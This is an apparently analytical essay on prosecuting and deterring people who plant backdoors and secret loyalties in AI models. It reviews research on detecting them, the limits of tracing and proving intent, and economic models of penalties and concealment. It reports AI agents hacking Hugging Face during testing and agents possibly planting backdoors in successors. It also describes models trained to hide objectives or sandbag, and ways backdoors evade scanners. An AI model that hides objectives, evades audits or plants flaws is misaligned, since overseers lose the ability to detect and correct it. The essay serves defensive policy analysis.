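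American prosecutors already have a policy against charging people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, helped develop it (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). The policy is weak protection because a later administration can change it without Congress. An exemption in the statute would be better, but it is hard to write.

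The Kill Switch bill generally covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing such as red teaming (deliberate attacks on a system to find its weaknesses). TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* points out that the Hugging Face attack, which helped inspire the bill, might not count under it because the attack began during an internal evaluation. A backdoor offence that exempted anything that starts as a test would have the same weakness. A rogue employee could call the work an experiment, and the exemption would still apply if a backdoor from a genuine experiment spread beyond the laboratory.

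It would be better to exempt researchers who follow certain rules. These could require them to record the backdoor and its purpose before they create it, keep the model away from people who haven't agreed to take part, and clearly label any version they publish. The rules would have to allow blind tests, in which one team hides a backdoor and another, told only that there may be one, tries to find it. The exercises that Banerjee and Aarne recommend, in which security companies try to poison frontier models, would also qualify if the developer had agreed and kept the poisoned versions out of public use.

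Pliny the Liberator, who planted text that reportedly weakened DeepSeek R1's safety guardrails, is a harder case. He later co-wrote an account of his method, but nothing suggests that DeepSeek had agreed to it, and ordinary people used the model. An exemption for anyone who publishes their work honestly would cover him, but it would also cover a saboteur who confessed after doing the damage. It therefore seems reasonable to require the developer's permission for tampering with a model the public uses, even if this exposes some well-meaning hackers to prosecution. Courts could still give them light sentences.

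### Who should be punished

An engineer who secretly plants a backdoor for money or revenge should bear the main penalty personally. A fine alone would mean little, because the engineer could never pay for the harm. The company is usually a victim, so punishing it automatically would be unfair. American law holds companies responsible for crimes that employees commit within their jobs and for the company's benefit, so a company would not normally be liable for the acts of a spy or a saboteur.

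But the company also decides whether one engineer can change a training run without anyone noticing. Slabe proposes an offence that takes this into account, based on a British law under which a large organisation is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud to benefit it, unless the organisation proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Under Slabe's offence, prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant developed and deployed it. The company would escape conviction if it proved that it took reasonable precautions.

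Slabe had rogue agents in mind, but the offence would work quite well for planted backdoors. It doesn't require anyone to identify the culprit, and the company holds most of the evidence about its own security. But an unused trigger has caused no harm, so prosecutors would have to wait for the damage, or legislators would have to add a separate penalty for seriously inadequate safeguards.

A company fine should not be the main punishment for an executive who orders a secret loyalty built into an AI system, because shareholders would pay it, and the executive may have deceived them too. Prison is a more direct threat to someone who is rich, well known and easy to find.

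Executives who merely fail to prevent a backdoor deserve different treatment. The US Supreme Court has upheld convictions of senior officers for offences they neither committed nor knew about but had the power to prevent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), for example, the president of a supermarket chain was fined $250 because a company food warehouse had rats. Slabe notes that the Court has largely limited criminal liability without fault to regulatory offences with modest penalties, so American courts would probably resist long sentences for executives who were not at fault. Proven negligence can justify longer sentences. Slabe helped to introduce workplace manslaughter laws in Australia that allow up to 25 years in prison for company officers whose negligence causes a death.

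### When an AI agent plants the flaw

When someone tells an AI agent to plant a backdoor, the law can treat the agent as a tool and hold that person responsible, much as if they had edited the weights themselves. But if no human wanted the backdoor, there may be nobody to convict of an offence that requires intent.

The Hugging Face attack raised the same problem. OpenAI was testing agents with reduced safeguards, and around 700 of them took part in the attack, according to an independent investigation that Slabe cites. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that reports on the incident would read like a criminal indictment if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". Yet Bailey told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as it stands. Prosecutors must show that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised,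 and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to hack anything.

A backdoor that an agent plants in its successor would be harder still to prosecute. The agent might have permission to edit the training data, and everything could happen on the developer's own computers, leaving no outside victim to complain. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, argued to Johnson that only the first company whose agents hacked someone could say it didn't know this might happen. After several such incidents across the industry, no developer can say so. That is a good argument for recklessness or negligence but a poor one for intent, because knowing that agents sometimes misbehave is different from wanting a particular backdoor. There is no confirmed case yet of an agent planting a backdoor unasked, so companies can still say they didn't know about that specific risk.

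The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes treating a company's AI as if it were an employee. Courts would infer a guilty state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct. Slabe objects that such a pattern may be difficult to prove, and this seems especially true of a backdoor, which might activate only once. The failure-to-prevent offence avoids the question of state of mind, since it depends only on what harm the system did and how careful the company was.

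Civil liability could cover much of the rest. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that under current law courts are unlikely to impose strict liability, meaning liability regardless of fault, on AI makers, at least if they consider AI socially useful. Victims would therefore have to prove negligence. The proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Ohm would go further and make developers strictly liable when an AI-related cyber incident kills or seriously injures someone, according to LaCasse.

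A large difference between the penalties for deliberate and accidental backdoors would tempt executives to give vague orders. If ordering a secret loyalty meant twenty years in prison and failing to prevent one meant a fine, an executive could tell an AI agent to "make sure the next model looks after our interests," leave the details to the agent, and later blame it. American courts can treat people who deliberately avoid learning an obvious fact as if they knew it, which would help in a flagrant case. Prosecutors would still need to see the messages between the executive and the agent. If no other employee was involved, those messages might be the only evidence, so developers should have to store them where executives can't delete them.

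## How likely is a backdoor to be found, traced and proved?

Most people who plant a backdoor would probably escape punishment, because four things have to go wrong for them. Somebody must discover the backdoor, investigators must trace it to a person, the evidence must show that the person acted deliberately, and the person must be somewhere a court can reach. Certainty of punishment is the product of these four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps succeeded:

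certainty = P(discovered) × P(traced) × P(shown to be deliberate) × P(brought to court)

Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI backdoors. If, for illustration, they were 0.3 for discovery, 0.3 for tracing, 0.5 for proving intent and 0.5 for the court stage, their product would be 0.0225, or about 2%. A ten-year sentence would then amount to an expected twelve weeks in prison. Even if all four probabilities were 0.8, the law would reach only 41% of offenders.

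Doubling any one of the four probabilities doubles the result, but the lower ones have more room to rise. Perfect detection would raise certainty from about 2% to 7.5%, while perfect proof of intent would raise it only to 4.5%.

### Discovery depends on access

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover a hidden objective that its researchers had planted. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers spent months training a version of the company's model Claude to seek high marks from the software that grades answers during training, regardless of what users wanted. They taught it 52 invented quirks of that software, such as higher marks for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to conceal the objective when questioned.

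Four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. Three had its weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts through an API, and failed despite extensive efforts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that most outside auditors also have only API access. The experiment used just one model, which did have a hidden objective, so no team had to establish that a model didn't have one.

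Access matters because an auditor who can only question the model has to find a prompt that triggers the behaviour. If the trigger is three random words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities. An auditor with the weights can look for unusual internal activity on ordinary prompts, and one with the training data can search for the examples that taught the behaviour. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that Anthropic later built to play the same game. They solved it in 13% of attempts, or 42% when many agents pooled their findings. Tools for examining the model's internal activity and searching its training data were key to their success.

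Lamerton and Roger found an even larger gap with their secretly loyal models. None of five ways of questioning the models exposed the loyalty unless the auditor already knew which politician the models favoured, and even then none worked in more than 17% of attempts. Checking the training data worked better. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, an AI monitor read a sample of 100 and gave seven its highest concern rating. Five of those seven were poisoned. These numbers are small, but one suspicious document is enough to start an investigation.

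Looking inside a model doesn't always help, however. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI investigator on 56 models with hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties. The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts by chatting alone and in 58% with the best additional tool, which sampled a wide range of text from the model without examining its internals. Results varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the behaviour in. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a current model would probably do better. But these rates may overstate a prosecutor's chances, because the investigator had ten guesses per attempt and a prosecutor would have fewer.

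### What the detection tools of 2026 can do

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for models whose weights are available. The scanner relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise their poisoned training examples. The right prompts can make them repeat fragments of those examples, including the trigger. Partial or garbled versions of a trigger often work too, which narrows the search. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models poisoned to give a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. In tests on six models poisoned to write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of them.

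Thirteen clean models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. The false-alarm rate matters because backdoors are presumably rare. If one in 1,000 models on a public sharing site has a backdoor, a scanner that catches 88% of those and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest would raise about eleven alarms per 1,000 models, ten of them false.

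In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models to test whether a defender who knows what bad behaviour to look for can recover the trigger. Their most successful method tried about 24,000 strings and ranked them by how often they produced that behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 test settings, but this somewhat overstates the method's success because the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. In one model, 97% of the random strings also produced the behaviour. Hughes and colleagues therefore treat finding a string that works as evidence that someone can bring the behaviour out, but not as proof that anyone planted it.

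Newer methods can detect a backdoor without finding its trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The copy doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, so the two models still differ on the trigger and, less strongly, on related prompts. In one test, the trigger was an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The difference between the models was about 200 standard deviations above normal on prompts that set off the backdoor, and about four above on near misses. An auditor who hadn't guessed the trigger might therefore still notice unusual results on questions about Hogwarts.

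*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) compares a model's answers before and after fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) and looks for content that recurs only in the later version's answers. The researchers tested the method on 216 poisoned models and had few false alarms on clean ones. The method needs a clean earlier version of the model, which may not exist if a company built in a secret loyalty from the start.

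Auditors can also wrongly flag innocent models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute exercise in which auditors tried to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming. They first judged only one model correctly and flagged all three innocent ones. With more tools, they judged two correctly.

All these figures assume that a capable auditor examines the model. The actual chance of discovery is lower, because many models will never get such an examination and some offenders can influence who carries it out. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the US government bodies able to test advanced models are all in the executive branch. These bodies have good reason to look for hidden loyalty to China or an AI company, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the president. A company's internal auditors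 have a similar problem if they report to the chief executive.

### A mathematical limit on detection

Some backdoors may be impossible to detect in practice, however good the tools become. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that hires a contractor to train a model for approving loans. The contractor keeps a secret key that shows how to alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it. Such a backdoor is undetectable if every test T that runs in a feasible time gives almost the same results on backdoored and clean models:

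| Pr[T flags a backdoored model] − Pr[T flags a clean model] | ≈ 0

The paper proves two versions of this. One applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It uses digital signatures, the technique that lets a computer check that a software update is genuine. Someone who can only query the backdoored model cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. This guarantee does not cover an auditor who can examine the model itself.

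The other version of the theorem applies even when the auditor has the weights and all the training data. The contractor leaves the training data unaltered and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. But the proof covers just two simple training methods, one of which is for networks with a single hidden layer. Large language models have many layers and a very different training process, so the theorem does not show that anyone can hide an undetectable backdoor in a chatbot. Both versions also assume that no computer can solve certain mathematical problems in a feasible time, as much of modern cryptography does.

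*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender can learn the rule for what counts as a trigger if the model learned it only from the responses attached to poisoned examples. The defender can do this by repeating the training with as many examples of the same kind. A rule that is too hard to learn therefore can't be planted this way. The defender needs the weights and a supply of inputs known to set off the backdoor, so the result is more useful for analysing a backdoor after an incident than for finding one. It also doesn't cover someone who edits the weights or tampers with the random numbers, so an insider who controls the training might still get the strongest kind of secrecy, which an outsider who can only post text cannot.

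### Tracing a backdoor to a person

A finished model contains no record of who introduced a particular behaviour, so investigators depend on the developer's records. Banerjee and Aarne recommend strict access controls, logs that nobody can alter, and records of where training data came from. Suppose an auditor recovers a trigger phrase from a coding model, and the developer finds it in 250 documents in its archived data. The data records should show whether these came from the web, a supplier or an internal file. If the file was internal, the access records should show which account added it and when, and the training logs may show that the same account was used to switch off a filter the day before.

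If someone edited the weights directly, there are no documents to find. Investigators can instead test the copies that developers save during training. If Tuesday's copy is clean and Wednesday's has the backdoor, the suspects are the people who could change the model in between.

Tracing a backdoor to an account does not prove who planted it. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario of a poisoned coding agent, Chinese operatives use credentials stolen from several engineers, so the access records would point to innocent engineers. Hughes and colleagues warn that an insider may also delete the poisoned data. Outside auditors of an open-weight model usually never had that data. Microsoft's scanner could help because it extracts fragments of the data from the model, and these may remain in the weights after the original files are gone. But Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of such memorisation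 when they tried the scanner on a backdoor of their own.

Investigators may be unable to identify who planted a backdoor through text on a public website. The developer first has to find the right documents, which may number only a few hundred in an enormous training set. Its records might give a web address and the date of collection, but the author may have used a false name and other people may have copied the text to other sites. If the backdoor is discovered two years later, the site may no longer have any record of who posted the page. People know who planted the text that reportedly weakened DeepSeek R1's guardrails because the person responsible, Pliny the Liberator, disclosed it.

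No published experiment appears to have measured how often investigators can trace a backdoor to a person, so the 0.3 for tracing is even more of a guess than the 0.3 for discovery.

### Proving that somebody meant it

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) shows that intent can be hard to prove even when behaviour is easy to measure. The security company gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks and varied irrelevant details about the customer, sending 30,250 prompts. Without these details, 19% of the code was vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

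The guilty explanation is that somebody trained the model to sabotage software for groups the Chinese Communist Party dislikes. CrowdStrike considers this unlikely, though it says it lacks the information to determine the cause. It also offers an innocent explanation. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate these groups with bad things, which may then have affected the code it wrote for them. Researchers call this kind of spillover emergent misalignment.

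Some details support the innocent explanation. When CrowdStrike asked for payment code for a Tibetan financial institution, the result had serious security flaws but was not valid code, and a saboteur would want code the customer could install. The effect is also weak, since most of the code for Tibet was fine and nearly a fifth of the code was vulnerable even without a mention of Tibet. But a careful saboteur might want a weak effect because it is easy to deny. Luck is a less convincing explanation. CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of details, so about six might look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, but chance results would not cluster around topics that are politically sensitive in China.

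The training data would be the best evidence. Examples that paired Uyghur customers with deliberately flawed code would be damning, whereas ordinary political material would support the view that the flaws were accidental. DeepSeek could also train a copy without the political material and see whether the flaws disappeared. Messages between staff or an unexplained training step might show intent. DeepSeek released the model's weights but not its training data, so outsiders can do much less. They can check whether other companies' models with similar political training have the same problem, and whether the flaws follow a pattern that an attacker could exploit.

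Detection tools don't show whether someone planted a flaw deliberately. Haselhorst and colleagues' method looks for unusual behaviour whatever the cause, and they tested it on political censorship in Chinese models as well as on planted backdoors. Microsoft likewise warns that malicious acts and innocent failures can both produce behaviour that resembles a backdoor. A company may also inherit a flaw from another developer's model. CrowdStrike found similar biases in a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers.

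Intent is easier to prove when the trigger is arbitrary. Hardly anyone would believe that a model learned by accident to leak files whenever its input contains a particular string of twelve random characters. But users will almost never type that string, so they are also less likely to discover the backdoor by chance. A bias about a real topic shows up more often in ordinary use, but it is easier to explain as an accident of training.

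### The weakest link for each offender

The general example leaves out large differences between offenders. The numbers below are again guesses, chosen to show where each kind of case is most likely to fail.

| Offender | Discovered | Traced | Shown to be deliberate | Brought to court | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee of an AI company | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 8% |
| Executive who orders a secret loyalty | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 4% |
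| Publisher of an altered open-weight model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Stranger who posts poisoned text | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8% |
| Foreign intelligence officer | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.1% |

The main obstacle to punishing an employee is finding the backdoor. Once it is found, a company with good records has a fair chance of tracing the change, and the suspect usually lives nearby. Finding the backdoor is also the main obstacle with executives, who can influence the auditors, but proving intent is almost as hard. An executive can say that a model's political preferences were a product decision or an accident, and there may be few witnesses.

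People who publish altered models run a higher risk of discovery because anyone can download and scan the weights, but an account under a false name may keep them from being traced. Tracing is also the main difficulty with strangers who post poisoned text, so better scanners would do little to raise their risk unless websites and developers also kept better records.

The main obstacle to punishing foreign intelligence officers is bringing them to trial, because their own government is unlikely to hand them over. In this example, even if every backdoor they planted were found, their chance of punishment would rise only from 0.1% to about 0.5%.

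## Can a harsher penalty make up for a low chance of being caught?

It can, up to a point. If an employee who plants a backdoor has an 8% chance of being punished, a sentence of 12.5 years gives an expected one year in prison. To produce the same expected year, the sentence would have to be 125 years for a stranger who posts poisoned text and has a 0.8% chance of punishment, and 1,000 years for a foreign intelligence officer with a 0.1% chance. These percentages are guesses, but when punishment is very unlikely, the sentence needed exceeds a human lifetime.

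### Trading certainty for severity

The economist Gary Becker gave this argument its modern form in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from other uses of their time and money. For a risk-neutral offender, who cares only about the average outcome, the rule is:

offend if gain > p × S

Here p is certainty, S is severity expressed in money, and the gain is whatever the offence brings beyond what legal work would.

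Polinsky and Shavell's survey of the field, *Public Enforcement of Law* (1998), gives an example. A 25% chance of a $4,000 fine and a 10% chance of a $10,000 fine both cost the offender $1,000 on average, so they deter equally. The higher fine saves the state money because fewer inspectors are needed. By the same reasoning, the state should keep raising the fine and cutting inspectors until the fine takes everything the offender owns.

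Becker thought that England in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries had drifted into something like this policy of harsh punishments and a low chance of capture. A harsher sentence seems free next to the visible cost of police and courts. Legislators who worry about AI backdoors face the same temptation, because auditing models costs much more than raising the penalty in a statute.

He did not recommend the policy for ordinary crime, however. In his model, raising the certainty of punishment by a tenth has the same effect as raising its severity by a tenth only on people indifferent to risk. People who dislike risk respond more to severity, and people who enjoy it respond more to certainty. Judges in his day commonly believed that certainty mattered more, and the early American estimates he cites mostly supported this. If this is right, offenders tend to enjoy risk, so a very small chance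 of a very severe punishment deters them poorly.

Becker also corrected the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's rule that the less certain a punishment is, the more severe it should be. The rule holds if the certainty is fixed, but if the state can choose both certainty and severity, it should often increase both for more harmful offences. A low chance of detection is therefore a good reason for long sentences only where better auditing can't raise that chance.

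### Limits on how severe a penalty can be

Raising a fine above what the offender can pay adds no deterrence. In the simplest version of the theory, the right fine is the harm divided by the chance of punishment, so a backdoor that does $100 million of damage and has a 2% chance of being punished would call for a fine of $5 billion. A few AI companies could pay that, but an engineer with $1 million in savings would treat it exactly like a fine of $1 million.

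Punishing the dangerous act instead of the eventual harm eases this problem. Polinsky and Shavell describe a firm that stores chemicals in a poor-quality tank with a 10% chance of bursting and doing $10 million of damage. If the firm is penalized only when the tank bursts, the penalty must be $10 million, which the firm may not have. If it is penalized for using the tank at all, $1 million is enough. Similarly, a penalty for planting a backdoor can deter even if it is smaller than one that applies only after somebody triggers the backdoor.

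Longer prison sentences have limits too, because people care less about the distant future. Suppose someone minds each year in prison 10% less than the year before it. Ten years in prison would then seem as bad as 6.5 years without this discounting, twenty years as bad as 8.8, and a sentence that never ended as bad as ten. Doubling the sentence from ten years to twenty therefore adds only 35% to its deterrent force, while doubling the chance of punishment adds 100%. At a 2% chance of punishment, even the endless sentence deters only as much as about ten weeks of certain prison time. If the backdoor goes unnoticed for five years before an arrest, the same rate of discounting reduces the deterrent force by another 41%.

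Polinsky and Shavell note that the first years in prison may also hurt most, because of the shock of prison and the stigma of having been there. This seems especially true of AI engineers, who would lose a very well-paid career once convicted. A sentence of two or three years probably has most of the effect on them that any sentence could.

Deterrence also depends on what the offender believes the chance of punishment to be, and that belief may be wrong. For someone who is sure that nobody will ever find the backdoor, the expected penalty is zero however long the sentence. People who plant backdoors may be especially prone to underestimating the chance, since they will often have tested their work against the available scanners and seen it pass. Others may overestimate it, and a moderate sentence would be enough to deter them.

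Very harsh sentences can also lower the chance of conviction. Becker mentions that juries may refuse to convict, and there is good historical evidence that they did. In *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts*, Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018) studied records from 1772 to 1871 from the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. Over that period Parliament abolished the death penalty for one offence after another, and the American Revolution temporarily stopped Britain from transporting convicts overseas. They found that juries convicted more readily when punishments became milder. In a summary from the American Economic Association, Hjalmarsson argues that a death penalty for drug trafficking might deter nobody if the officials and jurors who had to apply it thought it excessive.

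Raising a sentence from ten years to twenty is a much smaller change than abolishing hanging, and American jurors usually don't know what sentence a defendant faces. But prosecutors do know, and they might offer a sympathetic young engineer a plea to a less serious charge. If doubling the sentence halves the chance of conviction, the expected sanction doesn't change.

Convicting innocent people weakens deterrence as well. If ε₁ is the chance that a guilty suspect escapes and ε₂ the chance that an innocent one is wrongly held liable, the difference that offending makes to a person's expected sanction is:

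(1 − ε₁ − ε₂) × p × S

Wrongful convictions weaken deterrence because somebody who might go to prison anyway has less to lose by committing the crime. Suppose that half of guilty engineers escape because investigators can't prove intent, and courts convict one innocent engineer in ten because an accidental flaw looked deliberate. Planting a backdoor then raises an engineer's chance of conviction from 10% to 50%, so the threat of prison is only 40% as strong as it would be if enforcement made no mistakes. A longer sentence can make up the difference, but it also makes each wrongful conviction worse.

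### What happens when offenders can hide

Becker's model treats the chance of punishment as outside the offender's control, but people who plant backdoors can lower it by choosing a rarer trigger, working through a colleague's account or deleting the poisoned data afterwards. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, showed that when offenders spend money on avoiding capture, the highest possible fine isn't necessarily the best one. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, argues more generally that a heavier penalty discourages the offence but also gives those who still commit it more reason to cover it up. The effort they put into the cover-up is a pure loss to society.

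A simple model shows how the two effects combine. It is purely illustrative, since nobody has measured how much effort it takes to hide a backdoor or how well the effort works. Let p₀ be the chance of punishment for an offender who makes no effort to hide. Concealment effort e costs the offender e and lowers the chance to p₀/(1 + e), so one unit of effort halves it and nine units cut it to a tenth. The offender's total cost is the effort plus the expected sanction:

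cost = e + p₀S/(1 + e)

More effort pays for itself until the last unit saves only as much expected sanction as it costs, which happens when 1 + e = √(p₀S). The lowest possible total cost is therefore 2√(p₀S) − 1, and the final chance of punishment is √(p₀/S). (If p₀S is below one, hiding isn't worth the trouble.)

To turn costs into numbers of offences, suppose 1,000 potential offenders have gains spread evenly between 0 and 100, in the same units as the sanction. Everyone whose gain exceeds the total cost commits the offence.

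| Chance of punishment without hiding | Sanction | Concealment effort | Final chance of punishment | Total cost | Number who offend | Number punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 9 | 1% | 19 | 810 | 8 |
| 10% | 4,000 | 19 | 0.5% | 39 | 610 | 3 |
| 40% | 1,000 | 19 | 2% | 39 | 610 | 12 |

Quadrupling the sanction reduces offending, but by much less than Becker's rule predicts. If offenders did not hide, the expected sanction would rise from 100 to 400. When they do hide, each offender's total cost roughly doubles, from 19 to 39, and the number of offences falls by a quarter. The 610 people who still offend put twice as much effort into concealment, and each is half as likely to be punished.

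In the model, quadrupling the underlying chance of punishment deters as many people as quadrupling the sanction, but it also catches four times as many of those who go ahead (12 instead of 3). This is a strong argument for spending on detection when both options are available, although the model leaves out the cost of detection.

Convictions are a bad guide to whether the harsher penalty has worked. The number of planted backdoors falls by 25%, but convictions fall from 8 to 3, which a minister could present as a drop of more than 60% in planted backdoors.

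The harsher penalty could even increase total harm if the remaining backdoors are worse. In this example, that would happen if each one did over a third more damage than before. Damage could rise this much if offenders make the trigger harder to find, because the backdoor may then stay active and expose users for longer. Posting under a better false name would not add to the damage.

The cost of concealment matters as much as the penalty. If an AI agent could hide the backdoor for a quarter of the cost, the total cost to an offender facing a sanction of 1,000 would fall from 19 to 9.75. The sanction would have to rise to about 3,700 to restore the old level of deterrence. Lawmakers may struggle to keep up, since sentences have a maximum and the cost of AI work has been falling quickly.

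Tabbach (2010), in *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance*, limits Malik's conclusion to fines. If prison is the only punishment, the best sentence is still the longest possible, presumably because an offender who avoids prison saves the state the expense of holding them. This seems a weak reason for long sentences here, since imprisonment costs little compared with the damage a serious backdoor could do.

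### Punishing the cover-up

One response is to punish concealment itself. Stanley (1995), in *Radar Detectors, Fixed and Variable Costs of Crime*, would treat speeding as a more serious offence if the driver used a radar detector, which warns of police radar. Every backdoor is hidden by definition, so an equivalent penalty for backdoors would have to cover extra steps to avoid being caught, such as deleting training records or using somebody else's password.

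Sanchirico is sceptical of punishing the cover-up, because it discourages concealment but also gives those who still conceal evidence a reason to hide that they did so. An employee who fears an additional sentence for deleting a log may forge a replacement. *Controlling Avoidance* (Tabbach and Nussim, 2008) likewise suggests that stiffer penalties for obstructing an investigation may backfire, and that making third parties such as lawyers and accountants liable for helping may work better.

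Stanley's proposal seems reasonable for concealment that is obvious once investigators have a suspect. If access records show that an engineer used a colleague's account, the court can lengthen the sentence without a separate investigation. Sanchirico's objection is stronger for a deletion that may itself go unnoticed, where tamper-proof logs would do more good than a longer sentence.

### Can a heavier penalty cause more crime?

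In the model above, a higher sanction can never make the offence more attractive when the choice is a single yes-or-no decision. The reason doesn't depend on the particular formula: any plan that works under a harsh penalty works at least as well under a mild one. Someone facing a sanction of 4,000 puts 19 units of effort into concealment and bears a total cost of 39. With the same effort and a sanction of 1,000, the total would be 24, and choosing the best level of effort for that sanction would lower it to 19. Stanley proves the result in general. It holds even if concealment is so effective that the expected sanction falls, because the extra effort spent on concealment more than offsets that fall.

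*On Punishment Severity and Crime Rates* (Friehe and Miceli, 2016) shows that deterrence grows slowly as sanctions rise. If the offender already chooses the best level of concealment and enforcement stays the same, one more unit of sanction raises the offender's total cost only by the current chance of punishment. In the table, that increase is 0.01 units at a sanction of 1,000 and 0.005 at 4,000, so each further increase in the sanction adds less deterrence.

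In their model, the police adjust their effort to the penalty, and a harsher law can increase crime only if the police respond by making less effort. With the numbers above, a sanction of 4,000 would deter less than the old sanction of 1,000 if the chance of punishment for an offender who does not hide fell from 10% to below 2.5%. That is a danger if a government passes a twenty-year sentence for planting backdoors and then considers the problem solved.

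In *Deterrence and avoidance* (2009), Nussim and Tabbach consider offenders who decide how much crime to commit as well as whether to commit any. They point out that a higher penalty can lead such offenders either to move to legal work or to invest more in avoiding punishment. If the second effect outweighs the first, harsher punishment or stronger enforcement can increase crime.

Stanley based his radar detector example on his brother Jeff, who bought a detector after the penalty for speeding went up and then sped more than before. Suppose a driver would gain 40 from speeding on one trip and 10 on another, and each trip takes 1 unit of effort. Without a detector, the police always catch him. A detector costs 15 and reduces his chance of being caught to 30%.

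With a fine of 10, the driver does best by speeding only on the valuable trip without a detector. He comes out 29 ahead, compared with 27 if he bought the detector and sped on both trips. With a fine of 20, speeding once without a detector brings 19, while buying one and speeding twice brings 21. Doubling the fine therefore doubles the offences, because the detector, once bought, lowers the expected fine on every trip. The driver is still worse off than with a fine of 10, and at a fine of 100 he stops speeding altogether.

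A reliable way to remove evidence from training records or get past a popular scanner would work like the detector, since its inventor could use it on many models. People who publish altered open-weight models under a series of false names could benefit most. An employee who plans a single backdoor would have no such reason to plant another, so a harsher penalty is much less likely to backfire with employees. Stanley's result concerns a middle range of penalties, and a high enough penalty deters everyone it can reach, so he doesn't conclude that penalties should be low.

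Nussim and Tabbach also find that better legal alternatives reduce both crime and avoidance. A hobbyist who can earn good money reporting flaws in AI models has less reason to plant a backdoor, and without one has nothing to hide. Such pay would do little to deter a spy or a chief executive.

Langlais (2008), in *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence*, adapts Malik's model to a case where criminals' efforts to hide and the state's efforts to find them reinforce each other. If criminals react more to the frequency of punishment than to its severity, the maximum fine is always the efficient choice. Yet tougher policies lead to fewer arrests and possibly to more crimes. Whether economic theory supports maximum penalties therefore depends on how offenders hide, which nobody knows for backdoors.

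### When a small backdoor costs as much as a large one

Heavier penalties can also change which crime people commit. In a model of price-fixing companies by Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013), a higher fine leads companies to hide better. The lower risk of discovery then makes a more serious offence worthwhile, and customers can end up paying a larger overcharge. This happens only where a leniency programme gives lighter treatment to companies that confess. Someone who has already put effort into hiding a backdoor thoroughly might similarly make it more ambitious.

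The problem is worse if the law punishes every version of an offence equally. If a thief loses a hand for stealing $5, he may as well take $5,000. Discouraging the more serious version of an offence is called marginal deterrence, a term that apparently comes from *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974; first published in 1970).

Equal sentences for all backdoors could make the more serious offence less risky to commit. A prank that many users trigger by accident might carry a 10% chance of punishment, while a backdoor in a weapon that responds to a single obscure marker might carry 2%. If both offences carry a twenty-year sentence, the prankster faces an expected two years and the saboteur about five months. Just to equalize the expected sentences, the law would have to limit the prankster's sentence to four years while keeping the saboteur's at twenty.

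Polinsky and Shavell point out that light sentences for small backdoors may fail to deter people from offending in the first place. The alternative is to raise the chance of catching the worst offenders, for example by auditing military models far more thoroughly than chatbots. This isn't possible when the same scanner looks for all kinds of backdoor, because the chance of detection can't be set separately for each. Sentences then have to vary with the harm, and the longest should apply only to the most harmful cases.

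Grading penalties also matters after someone has planted a backdoor. Britain sets a lower maximum penalty for making an attack tool than for using one, which gives a person who has second thoughts a reason to leave a backdoor dormant, but they should gain even more by telling the developer. Economic theory can't settle whether computer criminals pay attention to such differences, so answering that question requires data on attacks.

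### The offender who would control the prosecutors

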